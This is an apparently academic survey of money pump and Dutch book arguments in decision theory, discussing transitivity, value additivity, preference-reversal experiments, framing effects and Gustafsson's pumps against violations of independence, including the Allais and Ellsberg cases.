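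In this case the argument relies mainly on the dominance principle, and the pump adds little. The argument isn't circular, though, because the drinker has a reason to accept the principle that doesn't depend on transitivity. She will taste only one cup, and whichever colour comes up, the cup from ticket 1 will taste at least as good to her as the cup from ticket 2. But she can also keep her preferences if she rejects the principle and judges the tickets on their chances alone.

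### Can the exploiter always find suitable gambles?

Mongin accepts the dominance principle for the sake of argument but questions whether it always applies. His milder objection is that the exploiter cannot control what the drinker finds probable. If the drinker is certain that the wheel will not stop on red, ticket 3 loses its only advantage over ticket 1, and the cycle disappears. Showing her how the wheel works may not help, because she may not believe it.

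Mongin's description of what remains as a well-behaved ordering seems too generous. On blue and green, tickets 1 and 3 give cups that the agent ranks equally. If she ignores red, she is therefore indifferent between these two tickets while still preferring 1 to 2 and 2 to 3. The pump with the bonus can exploit this pattern with two strict preferences. Her doubts about the wheel are not part of her preferences between cups, and under the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, it is enough that someone with the same preferences who trusted the wheel would have to pay.

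The deeper objection is that an agent's preferences may depend on which event occurs. Mongin's example is a rock climber choosing between Mont Blanc (4,810 metres), Monte Rosa (4,633) and Gran Paradiso (4,061) for a climb in a year's time, without knowing whether he will be in excellent, fair or mediocre shape. He would find all three equally dull if he were in excellent shape and equally horrendous if he were in mediocre shape. If he were in fair shape, he would prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso but be indifferent between Monte Rosa and either of the others, because he notices only large differences.

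If the tickets depend on the agent's fitness, the exploiter can use only one strict preference, which applies if the agent is in fair shape. The cycle needs three, one for each comparison between tickets.

Mongin rejects the obvious remedy of spinning a wheel to choose the climber's mountain, because in decision theory a state of the world has to specify everything the agent is uncertain about. That gives nine states, one for each combination of fitness and colour. "Red" covers three of them, and the climber's preferences differ across the three, so Mongin concludes that the climber has no definite preferences given red.

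But the dominance principle applies directly to the nine states. The tickets assign mountains to colours as the earlier ones assigned cups, with Gran Paradiso as A, Monte Rosa as B and Mont Blanc as C. In the six states where the climber is in excellent or mediocre shape, he doesn't care which ticket he holds. In the state where he is in fair shape and the wheel stops on green, ticket 1 gives him Mont Blanc and ticket 2 gives him Gran Paradiso. In the other eight states he ranks the results equally, so he must prefer ticket 1. The other two comparisons work the same way on blue and red, so his preferences are cyclic again. The argument requires only that he is indifferent to the colours themselves and thinks each could come up when he is in fair shape.

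Mongin's objection still holds for an agent whose preferences change with every device the exploiter might use. He imagines an agent who is superstitious about colours and ranks the outcomes differently depending on where the wheel stops. Not every such superstition lets the agent escape the argument. He notes that if the agent's strict preference merely reverses on one colour, other gambles can produce a cycle. He concludes that the argument is valid but restricted in scope. It therefore does not establish Schumm's claim that nobody can plausibly give up the transitivity of indifference without also giving up the transitivity of preference.

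### What each method borrows

In his case for expected utility theory, Gustafsson relies on transitivity to argue for independence. He admits that arguing for transitivity from the dominance principle may therefore seem to assume part of what he wants to show about independence.

Dominance is closely connected to independence. In the restaurant example, the Thai booking is better if the restaurant stays open, and neither booking is better if it closes. Dominance therefore requires the diner to prefer the Thai booking, and so does independence. The agent with the millions violates both principles. Her reason is unrelated to transitivity, but it gives her grounds to reject a premise in the argument for transitivity.

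Gustafsson replies that he can rebut the usual counterexamples to the dominance principle with a separate pump that does not use transitivity. He also describes a narrower principle, which compares gambles only by the sure outcome each gives in each state. This principle is enough for the cups of coffee, and the agent with the millions can accept it, because her preference for certainty doesn't lead her to choose a gamble that is never better and sometimes worse. But it establishes transitivity only for sure outcomes, and his argument for independence needs transitivity for lotteries too.

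The souring approach does not rely on any part of independence, and Gustafsson considers it better in this respect. But it assumes part of transitivity itself, which the coffee drinker has reason to grant and the traveller does not. To argue against the traveller, a defender of the approach has to use either the pump for preferential gaps, with its rule of caution, or the tickets.

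## Whether the argument assumes that separate values add up

In *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps*, Frederic Schick objects that someone may accept each of three deals on its own without wanting all three together. The exploiter profits from the whole set, but his victim has agreed only to each deal separately, so the argument needs a further premise about how she values the set. Schick raised the objection against both Dutch books and money pumps, and it is easier to see in a Dutch book.

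### Three bets and a loss of ten cents

The addition rule of probability is that if two events cannot both happen, the probability that either happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Suppose a football fan gives Brazil a 0.3 chance of winning a tournament and France a 0.3 chance, but gives only a 0.5 chance to the winner being Brazil or France, where the rule requires 0.6. Suppose also that she treats these numbers as prices. She will pay or accept 30 cents for a bet that pays $1 if Brazil wins, 30 cents for the same bet on France, and 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if either team wins.

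A bookmaker sells her the bets on Brazil and France for 60 cents and buys the either-team bet from her for 50 cents. She is 10 cents down before the tournament starts, and the bets cannot win it back:

| Winner | Her two bets pay her | She pays on the bet she sold | Prices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | $1 | $1 | −10 cents | −10 cents |
| France | $1 | $1 | −10 cents | −10 cents |
| Another team | 0 | 0 | −10 cents | −10 cents |

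If her price for the either-team bet had been too high instead of too low, the bookmaker would have reversed the direction of the bets, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

Each bet is fair at her own prices. But the bookmaker needs her to make all three, and her prices for single bets do not determine what she would pay for several at once. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) lists the missing premise separately as the "Package Principle", which applies value additivity to bets: if an agent ought to pay X for one bet and Y for another, she ought to pay X + Y for the two together.

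Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, shows where the premise enters. Writing V for the value of a bet, the bookmaker needs both of these equalities:

V(Brazil) + V(France) = V(Brazil and France bets together) = V(either-team bet)

The fan would be inconsistent if she valued the pair of bets differently from the either-team bet, because they pay the same amounts in the same circumstances. But consistency does not require the pair to be worth the sum of its parts, so she can value it at 50 cents under either description. Once she has bought the Brazil bet for 30 cents, she will pay only 20 cents for the France bet, and the bookmaker makes nothing even though her prices for the single bets still break the addition rule.

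Schick therefore thinks that the threat of a sure loss supports only the claim that anyone safe from the bookmaker either has prices that obey the rule or does not value the bets independently of one another. The argument gives no reason to prefer the first option. In fact, if the fan did accept both equalities, the addition rule for her prices would follow immediately, without the bookmaker.

### The same step, one trade at a time

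The dean's candidate makes three swaps, one after another. Each swap, considered alone, is worth more than $20 to him. Together they give him back his original contract and cost him $60, and he would refuse them if the dean proposed all three at once. According to Schick, the dean succeeds only if the candidate values each new swap as though he had not made the others.

If the money pump needed value additivity, it would be circular. Suppose there are no bribes and the candidate assigns each swap a number, which is positive whenever he prefers the contract he would get. If his preferences are cyclic, all three numbers are positive, and so is their sum. But the three swaps together leave him where he started, so the package is worth zero. Nobody who sees that the swaps cancel out can have cyclic preferences and also value the swaps additively. Additivity would therefore rule out cyclic preferences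 without the money pump, and a defender of such preferences would have no reason to grant it.

Whether the pump needs additivity depends on why the candidate stops if he notices the pattern. Suppose he has made two swaps and holds B, and the dean offers him A for another $20 as the last offer. He refuses. No offer follows, so he cannot be refusing because of where the trade will lead. He also preferred A with $20 less to B when the story began. Perhaps he no longer does, in which case the preferences that the argument is about have changed. Perhaps he minds having paid $60 to get back to where he started. He is then choosing between outcomes that include their history, and his preferences among those outcomes may contain no cycle. Or he still prefers A at that price but refuses it because of the trades he has already made, which means rejecting Decision-Tree Separability. Under each explanation,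 he is no longer simply acting on his original preferences. The coffee drinker who foresaw the later offers was acting on hers, because she refused B in order to keep C, which she preferred to A−.

The candidate's deals also do not affect one another's value the way the two gloves of a pair do. The football fan still holds her Brazil bet when the bookmaker offers her the one on France, so she can sensibly let one affect the price of the other. The candidate holds one contract at a time, and after two swaps the only remaining effect of the earlier deals is that he has slightly less money. Armendt suggests that the money pump is the better target for Schick's objection, because its trades more clearly take place over time. But an earlier trade does not affect the worth of a later one just because time passes between them. The objection has more force against Dougherty's ice-cream pump, because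 Jones holds three pints throughout.

### When bets do not add up

Even for bets, Schick's objection matters only if reasonable people sometimes value a package at more or less than the sum of its parts. Armendt gives an example in which he has $2, the bus costs $1 and a cab costs $6. He would stake $1 on a die landing on six to win $6, since he could still take the bus if he lost. He would make the same bet on a five. But he wouldn't make both bets, because losing both would mean walking home.

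Part of the problem is that dollars are a poor measure of what he stands to lose, and a defender of Dutch books can reply by stating the stakes in units of value. Armendt then asks what reason would remain for refusing the pair. The natural one is that the two losses together matter more than the sum of each loss alone. But someone with this reason should also object to doubling the stake on a single number, and the Dutch book argument already assumes that an agent's odds do not depend on the size of the stake. That assumption comes from a view of belief on which confidence does not depend on what is at stake. A sailor may be more careful when deciding whether to take her boat out than whether to carry an umbrella, but she is equally confident in both cases that a storm is coming. Armendt concludes that the critic is rejecting this view of belief, not finding a fallacy in the argument.

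His reply covers packages that are worth less than the sum of their parts because losses pile up. He admits that it does not cover packages worth more than the sum. For example, someone might pay more for a broad insurance policy than for two narrower policies that together cover the same risks. He thinks plausible cases of this kind are harder to find, and that the critic would have to show they are widespread.

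Diecidue and Wakker (2002) describe a common kind of case in *Dutch books*. Suppose someone would rather have $9 for certain than a ticket that pays $20 if a coin lands heads, and would also rather have $9 than a ticket that pays $20 if it lands tails. These are the ordinary preferences of a cautious person. Together, the two tickets for the same toss pay exactly $20 however the coin lands, while the two sure payments total only $18. Each ticket pays when the other doesn't, so the pair is worth more to her than the sum of what each is worth alone. Armendt's point about stakes does not help here, because the case doesn't depend on losses becoming heavier as they accumulate. Measuring the payoffs in units of value instead of money explains her caution only if it comes from each extra dollar being worth less to her, and Diecidue and Wakker doubt that the value of money declines fast enough over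 such small sums.

Diecidue and Wakker also describe a roulette player who likes any $1 bet on a single number, whichever number it is. A winning bet brings $35 in profit, and there are 37 numbers. If he bets on all of them, he makes $35 on one, loses $36 on the others and is certain to end up a dollar poorer. The first bet gives him something to hope for, while later bets only raise a chance he already has. Doubling his stake on one number would not have the same effect, so Armendt's reply does not cover his reason for not adding up the bets either. Diecidue and Wakker regard this player as irrational, but not because of the sure loss alone, since the cautious person's preferences also lead to a sure loss and they call those preferences natural.

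### Consistency without a bookmaker

The same paper states exactly how much of the Dutch book argument consists of additivity. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti had used bets against a bookmaker to argue that a consistent person's uncertainty must take the form of probabilities. Diecidue and Wakker remove the bookmaker and the sequence of bets. They define a book as a list of one person's preferences between pairs of gambles in which the preferred gambles together pay less than the rejected ones whatever happens. The corresponding rule for markets, which economists call "no arbitrage", is that nobody should be able to combine trades at the going prices into a riskless profit.

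They then consider someone whose preferences between gambles are complete and transitive, and who has a fair price for every gamble. Nobody can make a book against her if and only if her preferences meet two conditions:

1. If one gamble pays more than another whatever happens, she prefers it.
2. If gamble f is at least as preferred as gamble g, then f with any third gamble h added is at least as preferred as g with h added.

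Meeting both conditions amounts to ranking gambles by their average payoff, for some assignment of probabilities.

Hardly anyone would dispute the preference for gambles that always pay more. De Finetti emphasised this preference, but Diecidue and Wakker agree with Schick that the rule about adding a gamble to both sides is the essence of the principle. The cautious person breaks that rule. If she has nothing else, she prefers $9 to the ticket on heads. If she already has the ticket on tails, she prefers the heads ticket, because adding it guarantees her $20, while adding $9 leaves her with either $9 or $29.

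Diecidue and Wakker find the rule reasonable for moderate sums, since receiving one more small gamble hardly changes a person's circumstances or needs. This reply works better for the bus passenger than for the woman who cares about how the gambles fit together, not how rich they make her. They therefore also study a weaker principle, which applies only to gambles that never hedge one another. This means that if one gamble pays more under one event than under a second, no other gamble in the set pays less under the first than under the second. She can accept this weaker principle, but it no longer forces her uncertainty to obey the addition rule.

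The full rule is easier to defend in a financial market. If anyone can buy and sell assets separately at fixed prices, a bundle that costs more or less than its parts gives traders a riskless profit, so market prices should add up. But a person who is not a trader can still value a bundle at more than its market price.

### A pump with a single payment

*Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* raises a difficulty for any scheme that needs its victim to accept several deals. If she cares about the net result of all her transactions, it is unclear why she should make all three bets in the essay's example. The essay tries to avoid the problem by imagining a second person with the same beliefs who cares only about the money from whichever transaction is in front of her. This person will certainly make the bets, but since she does not care about her net wealth, it is no longer obvious that losing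 money overall is a failure by her own standards. The author admits to being unhappy with the premise that her choices are irrational.

A money pump against a short-sighted victim has the same difficulty, but the Upfront Money Pump does not. The coffee drinker makes only one trade, and she judges it by the final outcomes. The argument doesn't require any set of accepted deals to be worth the sum of its members, so Schick's disjunction does not arise. A critic has to reject one of the argument's six premises to block it, and value additivity is not among them.

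The argument does need something like additivity if the exploiter wants a large sum. The million-dollar version assumes that her losses never change what she will pay for the better cup. She may well deny this, because a person who has lost a million dollars may need the cent more than the better cup. But the size of the loss only makes the example more vivid. Armendt similarly observes that letting the bookmaker raise the stakes in a Dutch book mainly turns tiny losses into larger ones.

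### Pumps built from market prices

Economists also look for money pumps in records of what people buy, and these pumps do assume something about the value of money. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) begins with a buyer who faces two sets of prices. Suppose that in January apples cost $1 and pears $2, and she buys one apple and two pears for $5. In June the prices are reversed, and she buys two apples and one pear, again for $5. In each month, the basket she chose in the other month would have cost $4. A trader who knows her plans can sell her each basket in the month she wants it and buy the same basket in the other month, when it costs $4. He makes a dollar each month and ends with no fruit.

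Her purchases do suggest a cycle in her preferences. Economists infer that a buyer prefers what she buys to anything cheaper that she could have bought. By that test, she prefers her January basket to her June basket and her June basket to her January basket.

Lanier and colleagues define a money pump more broadly than this. They compare what the buyer spent with what the same baskets would have cost in a different order at the same sets of prices, and count any saving as a pump. Suppose another buyer ranks baskets by the number of apples multiplied by the number of pears. In January each fruit costs $1 and she has $4 to spend, so she buys two of each. In June each fruit costs $2 and she has $16, so she buys four of each. She spends $4 + $16 = $20. If she had bought four of each in January and two of each in June, she would have spent $8 + $8 = $16, so under this definition she is a money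 pump worth $4.

Yet she has maximised a utility function in both months. In June she chose the larger basket when she could also have afforded the smaller one. In January she could not afford the larger basket, so choosing the smaller one does not show that she preferred it. The trader profits because she was poor when fruit was cheap and richer when it was expensive. He buys extra fruit in January and stores it until June, and she could have done the same only by borrowing.

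Her purchases count as a pump under the definition because of a result that Lanier and colleagues take from earlier work by Brown and Calsamiglia. A set of purchases contains no pump exactly when every purchase maximises the same well-behaved utility function minus the money spent. Two of each is her best choice in January only if four of each, which costs $4 more, is worth at most $4 more to her. Four of each is her best choice in June only if it is worth at least $8 more to her than two of each. Her purchases fail the condition because no fixed dollar values for the two baskets can meet both requirements.

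A price-based pump of this kind therefore assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the buyer whenever she spends it, whatever her income. Expected utility theory does not require this strong form of linearity. Lanier and colleagues prove that the total a trader can extract equals the smallest amount of "utility minus spending" that the buyer must have wasted. That amount is $4 for the buyer in the example, but she was never trying to maximize utility minus spending. Someone who was trying to do so could also lose money despite having consistent preferences, for instance by responding to out-of-date prices.

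Other economists use a narrower test. The indices of Echenique and colleagues (2011) and Smeulders and colleagues (2013) count only trades that exploit cycles in the preferences a buyer's purchases reveal. By this test, the buyer who twice passed over a cheaper basket would count as exploitable, but the one whose income rose would not.

### Experiments that pumped people

Psychologists have found a common pattern of choice that seems open to a money pump. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, describes two bets used in several experiments. The P-bet has 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The $-bet has 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Many people choose to play the P-bet but set a higher selling price on the $-bet. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this reversal in 1971. It appeared in 42.5% of comparisons when the payoffs were imaginary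 and people named selling prices, and in 32.1% when people played for real. The opposite reversal appeared in fewer than 5% of comparisons in both cases. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding in 1979. When their participants chose the P-bet, the choice conflicted with their stated prices 56% of the time if they received a fixed payment, and 70% of the time if they played for money.

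Suppose someone prices the $-bet at $5 and the P-bet at $3 but would rather play the P-bet. If she will trade at those prices, an experimenter can sell her the $-bet for $5, give her the P-bet in exchange for it, and then buy the P-bet back for $3. She ends up with no bet and $2 less than she started with.

Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, put people through losing trades of this kind. According to Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, participants whose choices and prices conflicted had to make a cycle of trades that lost them money, and then faced the same tasks again. They quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and they kept doing so in new tasks with different bets.

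Because the trades were compulsory, these people could not keep their preferences and decline a trade, as Schick's agent can. They could stop the losses only by changing their answers. Later experiments suggest that they did more than find a way around the rules. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found in 2003 that the effect carried over to hypothetical choices that nobody could exploit, including lotteries over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. People changed their answers mainly by lowering their prices for the $-bet. This fits Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation that people asked to name a price start from the prize and adjust too little for the small chance of winning it. If that is right, many of the participants did not have cyclic preferences between bets and sums of money. Their answers depended on whether the experimenter asked for a choice or a price, and the losses led them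 to correct the price.

People may not need to lose money for this correction to occur. In 2007 Cherry and Shogren found similar effects when they explained money pumps with hypothetical examples. Ordinary trading seems to have less effect. When Loomes and colleagues had people trade repeatedly in markets where nobody exploited individual inconsistencies, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank, but the preference reversals persisted. They note that open money pumping in everyday life occurs mostly in confidence tricks, and suggest that people avoid these by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door, more than by making their preferences consistent.

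## Non-linear valuation of amounts and of chances

Someone can consistently care less about each further life saved than about the one before, but they become inconsistent if they also care less about each further death than about the one before. In *Feeling Moral*, a later version of a 2008 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and decision-making, describes a choice that shows the difference.

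A disease threatens 500 people, and an official has the resources for one of two programmes. One saves 400 people for certain. The other has a 90% chance of saving all 500 and a 10% chance of saving nobody. According to Yudkowsky, most people choose the certain programme when the options are described this way, but most choose the gamble when the same options are described in terms of deaths. In that version, 100 people will die for certain under one programme, while under the other there is a 90% chance that nobody dies and a 10% chance that all 500 do. Yudkowsky gives no figures for these majorities, and we can't infer from them how many individuals would switch.

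Suppose the official values saving n lives at n^0.4, so each extra life adds less than the one before. Suppose she also counts n deaths as a loss of n^0.4.

| Description | Certain programme | Gamble | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 400^0.4 = 10.99 | 0.9 × 500^0.4 = 10.81 | Certain programme |
| Deaths | −(100^0.4) = −6.31 | −0.1 × 500^0.4 = −1.20 | Gamble |

If she used only the first row, her preferences would be consistent. If she were told that 100 of the 500 will die, she would work out that 400 survive, value this at 10.99 as before, and choose the certain programme again. A curve that assigns one number to each final result gives the same number however that result is described.

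Yudkowsky thinks the certain programme is the wrong choice in any case, because the gamble saves 450 people on average and the value of saving a life does not decline as more are saved. The demand for consistency does not support this claim about the value of lives. If the 500 were the last people alive, an official might reasonably refuse a one-in-ten chance of extinction to save another hundred. To prefer the certain programme, though, her valuation of lives must curve fairly sharply. With a square root in place of the power 0.4, the gamble comes out slightly ahead, at 20.12 to 20.

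An official who uses both rows will pay to switch in each direction. Suppose she has funded the gamble. An adviser describes the programmes by lives saved, and she pays him $1 to switch to the certain one. He then describes them by deaths, and she pays him another $1 to switch back, which leaves her with the gamble again and $2 less.

If she foresaw the second switch, she would refuse the first, but the adviser can ask for payment at the start, as the exploiter does in the Upfront Money Pump. He first describes the programmes by deaths. He tells her that he will later describe them by lives saved and offer her the certain one in exchange for the gamble, unless she pays him $1 now to leave her alone. She knows she would accept the later offer, but while she is thinking about deaths, she would much rather keep the gamble. So she pays to keep a programme she already had.

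She could say that she changed her mind between the two descriptions, and that paying for that reason is not inconsistent, but she has learned nothing new about the programmes. She could also say that 400 people surviving and 100 of the 500 dying are different outcomes. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them, and it is hard to see what difference between these two she could care about. Her mistake is therefore visible before the adviser takes any of her money.

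The two descriptions have different starting points. Lives saved are counted from an outcome in which everyone dies, and deaths from one in which everyone lives. The same reversal can occur with money. Someone who values each gain at the square root of its size, starting from zero, prefers £50 for certain (valued at 7.07) to an even chance of £100 (valued at 5). If she is first given £100 and values each loss at minus the square root of its size, she prefers an even chance of losing it all (−5) to a certain loss of £50 (−7.07). In both cases she is choosing between ending up with £50 and an even chance of ending up with £100 or nothing.

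### Can a trader exploit curved utility of money?

In October 2009 Stuart Armstrong posted an argument on the forum LessWrong that anyone whose utility for money is non-linear is open to a money pump. He soon withdrew it, and his *Post retracted* (2009) sketches the argument and what was wrong with it.

The argument used a contract that pays £1 or £2 with equal chances, an average of £1.50. Someone with curved utility will usually value it at a different amount. Armstrong proposed buying or selling large numbers of these contracts at that person's own price. Over many contracts, the average payoff would be close to £1.50, so he would almost certainly profit.

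Suppose a saver's utility is the logarithm of her total wealth, and she has £10 and one contract that pays £1 or £2 with equal chance. The contract is worth about £1.489 to her, since 11.489 is the amount whose logarithm is midway between those of 11 and 12, so she will sell it for £1.49. The trader makes a penny on average, but he can buy from her only if she already holds a contract, and each sale removes a risk that she was willing to pay to avoid. Once she has sold her contracts, he can gain nothing more from her. Homeowners do the same when they buy fire insurance for more than their average loss. The insurer profits, but the homeowner has not paid for something she could have kept for free, because she bore the risk of fire before she bought the insurance.

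The scheme looks more promising against a gambler whose utility rises faster than his wealth. If his utility is the square of his wealth and he has £10, he will pay a little over £1.51 for a contract. If the trader keeps selling him contracts, the gambler will probably lose his money gradually. But he has a small chance of becoming very rich through a long run of luck, and he values this so highly that every purchase raises his expected utility. To be certain of ruining him, the trader would need unlimited funds to cover the gambler's winnings in the meantime. A trader with limited funds might lose everything to him, as pengvado, one of Armstrong's readers, pointed out.

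In the discussion below the post, Yudkowsky made the more basic objection that a consistent utility function applies to a person's total money, not to changes in it. At small stakes, this leaves the trader little to exploit. If the saver had £100 instead of £10, she would value the contract at £1.499, a tenth of a penny below its average payoff.

Before giving up, Armstrong tried one more argument, using two contracts on the same coin toss. One pays £1 on heads and the other pays £1 on tails. He reasoned that a cautious person would value each at less than 50p, so he would pay her for the right to buy each contract from her for less than 50p if she ever owned it. He would then sell her the pair for £1, their guaranteed combined payout, and use his rights to buy them back for less.

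Pengvado answered by calculating the saver's prices. Her expected utility starts at 1, the base-10 logarithm of 10, and each trade below is priced to leave it unchanged.

| Step | Cash | Contracts held |
|---|---|---|
| Start | £10 | None |
| Buys both contracts for £1 | £9 | Heads and tails |
| Sells the heads contract for 51.249p | £9.51249 | Tails |
| Sells the tails contract for 48.751p | £10 | None |

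While the saver holds both contracts, she is certain of £1. Selling the heads contract would expose her to risk, so she asks for more than 50p for it. After that sale, the tails contract is the only risky thing she owns, so she will sell it for less than 50p. The two prices add up to exactly £1, so the trader makes nothing.

Armstrong's scheme requires the saver to commit to two prices, each of which she would accept only for a contract held on its own. She has no reason to do that, because she can see that the trader's rights cover both halves of a certain pound. In Schick's terms, the trader needs her values for the two contracts to be additive, and they are not. Armstrong wrote afterwards that he had reasoned like an investor, who has to price each asset correctly, when he should have reasoned like someone maximising utility. He also reported that his own attempt to prove Yudkowsky wrong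 had convinced him. The saver is only one example, but the general proof that a utility maximiser cannot be pumped does not depend on the shape of the utility curve.

### A pump for independence

The agent in the example with the millions prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. No curve for the value of money fits both preferences. Gustafsson's Independence Money Pump uses two offers to exploit her.

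Suppose she holds a ticket for a game with a die and a coin. If the die shows five or six, she gets nothing. If it shows one to four, someone tosses the coin, and she wins $3 million on heads and nothing on tails. The ticket therefore gives her a one-in-three chance of $3 million. The exploiter tells her in advance about both offers:

1. Before the die is thrown, she can pay him $1 to leave her alone with her ticket.
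2. If she refuses and the die shows one to four, he will offer her $1 million for the ticket before the coin toss.

At the second offer, she would choose $1 million for certain over an even chance of $3 million. Refusing the first offer therefore gives her a two-in-three chance of $1 million, while accepting it gives her a one-in-three chance of $3 million, less a dollar. She prefers the chance of $3 million, and if a dollar is too little to reverse that preference, she pays.

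| Result | Pays $1 at the start | Refuses, then sells the ticket | Refuses both offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die shows 1–4, coin lands heads | $3 million − $1 | $1 million | $3 million |
| Die shows 1–4, coin lands tails | −$1 | $1 million | $0 |
| Die shows 5 or 6 | −$1 | $0 | $0 |

She chooses between the first two columns, because she knows she would not turn down the million. But she could have had the third column by refusing both offers, and it is a dollar better than the first whatever happens. In effect, she pays to avoid an offer she knows she would be glad to accept.

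Her reason for violating independence also leads her to pay. Before the throw, she might get nothing whichever option she chooses, so she prefers to try for the larger prize. After a throw of one to four, one of her options no longer carries that risk. Her views about the prizes haven't changed, but she no longer wants to make the choice she wanted a minute earlier.

Accepting either offer ends the series, so the argument doesn't require her to trust her own rationality after a mistake. Gustafsson uses the same premises as in the argument against cyclic preferences, with these offers in place of the earlier ones. The premises don't include transitivity or completeness, but they do include Decision-Tree Separability, which critics charge brings independence into the argument.

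Armstrong had described a simpler pump for such preferences in *Money pumping*, posted in November 2009. Applied to the same game, the agent begins with a ticket that pays $1 million if the die shows one to four. She pays a dollar to swap it for the ticket with the coin toss. If the die then shows one to four, she pays another dollar to swap back. She ends up a dollar or two poorer than if she had never traded. But as Armstrong noted, someone who looks ahead can avoid this loss, so Gustafsson's version puts the payment first.

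Armstrong also distinguished strong money pumps from weak ones. A strong pump returns everyone to their starting position, so the exploiter can repeat it until the victim has no money left. A weak pump returns the victim only to where she would have been had she never traded. By then the die has settled part of the lottery, and the exploiter has to wait for another one. In Armstrong's analysis, intransitive preferences allow strong pumps, while violations of independence allow only weak ones, so someone who violates independence loses less money in practice. On Gustafsson's view, this difference doesn't affect whether the preferences are rational, because preferences are irrational if they would force her to pay in even one possible situation.

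In one reply to readers, Armstrong discussed people who dislike uncertainty because it makes them nervous. He suggested that most people would see paying someone to remove the uncertainty as buying a service at the time, but as being money-pumped afterwards. If the nervousness matters to them, it belongs in the description of the outcome. A million dollars after an anxious wait is then a different outcome from a million dollars without one, and their preferences may satisfy independence. The agent with the millions can't use this defense if she feels no nervousness and simply gives extra weight to certainty.

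### The Allais lotteries

The best-known violation of independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. It involves four lotteries, each of which one can picture as a draw from 100 numbered balls.

| Lottery | Ball 1 | Balls 2–11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

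Many people prefer L1 to L2 because L1 makes them millionaires for certain. They also prefer L4 to L3, since they will probably win nothing in either case and a 10% chance of $5 million seems better than an 11% chance of $1 million. But the lotteries in each pair differ only on the first eleven balls, where L1 pays the same as L3, and L2 the same as L4. The other 89 balls pay $1 million in both L1 and L2, and nothing in both L3 and L4.

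These preferences break a rule that Gustafsson calls Independence for Constant Outcomes. Under this rule, if two lotteries share the same chance of some sure outcome, replacing that outcome in both with another sure outcome must not reverse the preference between them. As with the millions, no utility function fits these preferences. With the utility of nothing set at 0, preferring L1 requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and preferring L4 requires it to be smaller.

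The pump with the die does not automatically work on someone with Allais preferences. It requires her to have a preference between $1 million for certain and a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million, the two prospects at stake if one of the first eleven balls is drawn, and Allais preferences do not imply one. Gustafsson therefore uses a second pump, in which a coin toss gives her L3 on heads and L2 on tails. After the toss, the exploiter will offer to swap L3 for L4 or L2 for L1 for two cents. She would pay in either case, because she prefers L4 to L3 and L1 to L2.

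Before the toss, these replacements do nothing for her:

| | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| L3 on heads, L2 on tails | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| L4 on heads, L1 on tails | 5% | 50% | 45% |

She knows that she will pay two cents after the toss and that paying won't change her overall chances. So when the exploiter offers, before the toss, to leave her alone for one cent, she accepts. She could have had the same chances for free by turning down every offer.

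This argument adds a form of dominance to the premises of the first pump. It requires her to prefer one gamble to another if both give the same chances of the same prizes, except that every prize in the second comes with a larger deduction. Gustafsson argues that even a very cautious person can accept this, because the gamble with the larger deductions is no safer. Neither of the two Allais preferences by itself conflicts with the premise. Someone who holds them because she values certainty therefore has no reason to reject the premise, and it does not beg the question against her.

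The same pump works when the chances are unknown. In an example from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black to win $100, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because in each case they know how many balls would win. Suppose a coin toss gives such a person the bet on "red or yellow" on heads and the bet on black on tails. If she swaps to the bet she prefers after the toss, she will hold "black or yellow" on heads and red on tails. Before the toss, both arrangements give her an even chance of winning whatever colour is drawn, so her dislike of unknown chances gives her no reason to prefer either. But she would pay two cents for the swap after the toss, so she will pay one cent beforehand to avoid it.

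### What the stronger version of independence needs

The pump with the die shows at most that mixing must not reverse a preference. The usual axioms of expected utility theory include a stronger rule, that someone who prefers A to B must also prefer a chance of A to the same chance of B when the rest of each lottery is the same. Gustafsson points out that the weaker rule cannot replace the stronger one, even together with completeness, transitivity and continuity.

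The difference matters for someone whose preference disappears in the mixture without reversing. Suppose a man prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, but is indifferent between a two-in-three chance of $1 million and a one-in-three chance of $3 million. He has no reason to pay the exploiter a dollar at the first offer, since by refusing he gets something he likes just as much and keeps the dollar. Gustafsson turns his indifference into a reversal by reducing the smaller prize by a dollar:

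1. He still prefers $999,999 for certain to an even chance of $3 million, because a dollar is too little to change his mind.
2. He prefers a two-in-three chance of $1 million to a two-in-three chance of $999,999.
3. He is indifferent between a two-in-three chance of $1 million and a one-in-three chance of $3 million, so he prefers the latter to a two-in-three chance of $999,999.

His preferences now have the same pattern as those of the agent with the millions, with $999,999 as the smaller prize, so the pump works on him.

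The second step uses a principle of stochastic dominance, on which making one prize worse while leaving its probability unchanged makes the lottery worse. The third step uses transitivity. Completeness is also needed, to rule out someone who prefers A to B but doesn't rank the mixtures. A person who rejects independence because she values certainty can easily accept the second step, since a smaller prize at the same odds is no more certain. Her reasons also don't commit her to cycles or preferential gaps. But a person who doubts transitivity or completeness has no reason to accept the stronger conclusion until other arguments have answered those doubts. For example, the traveller who stays indifferent between Austin and Boston despite a one-dollar charge would reject the inference in the third step.

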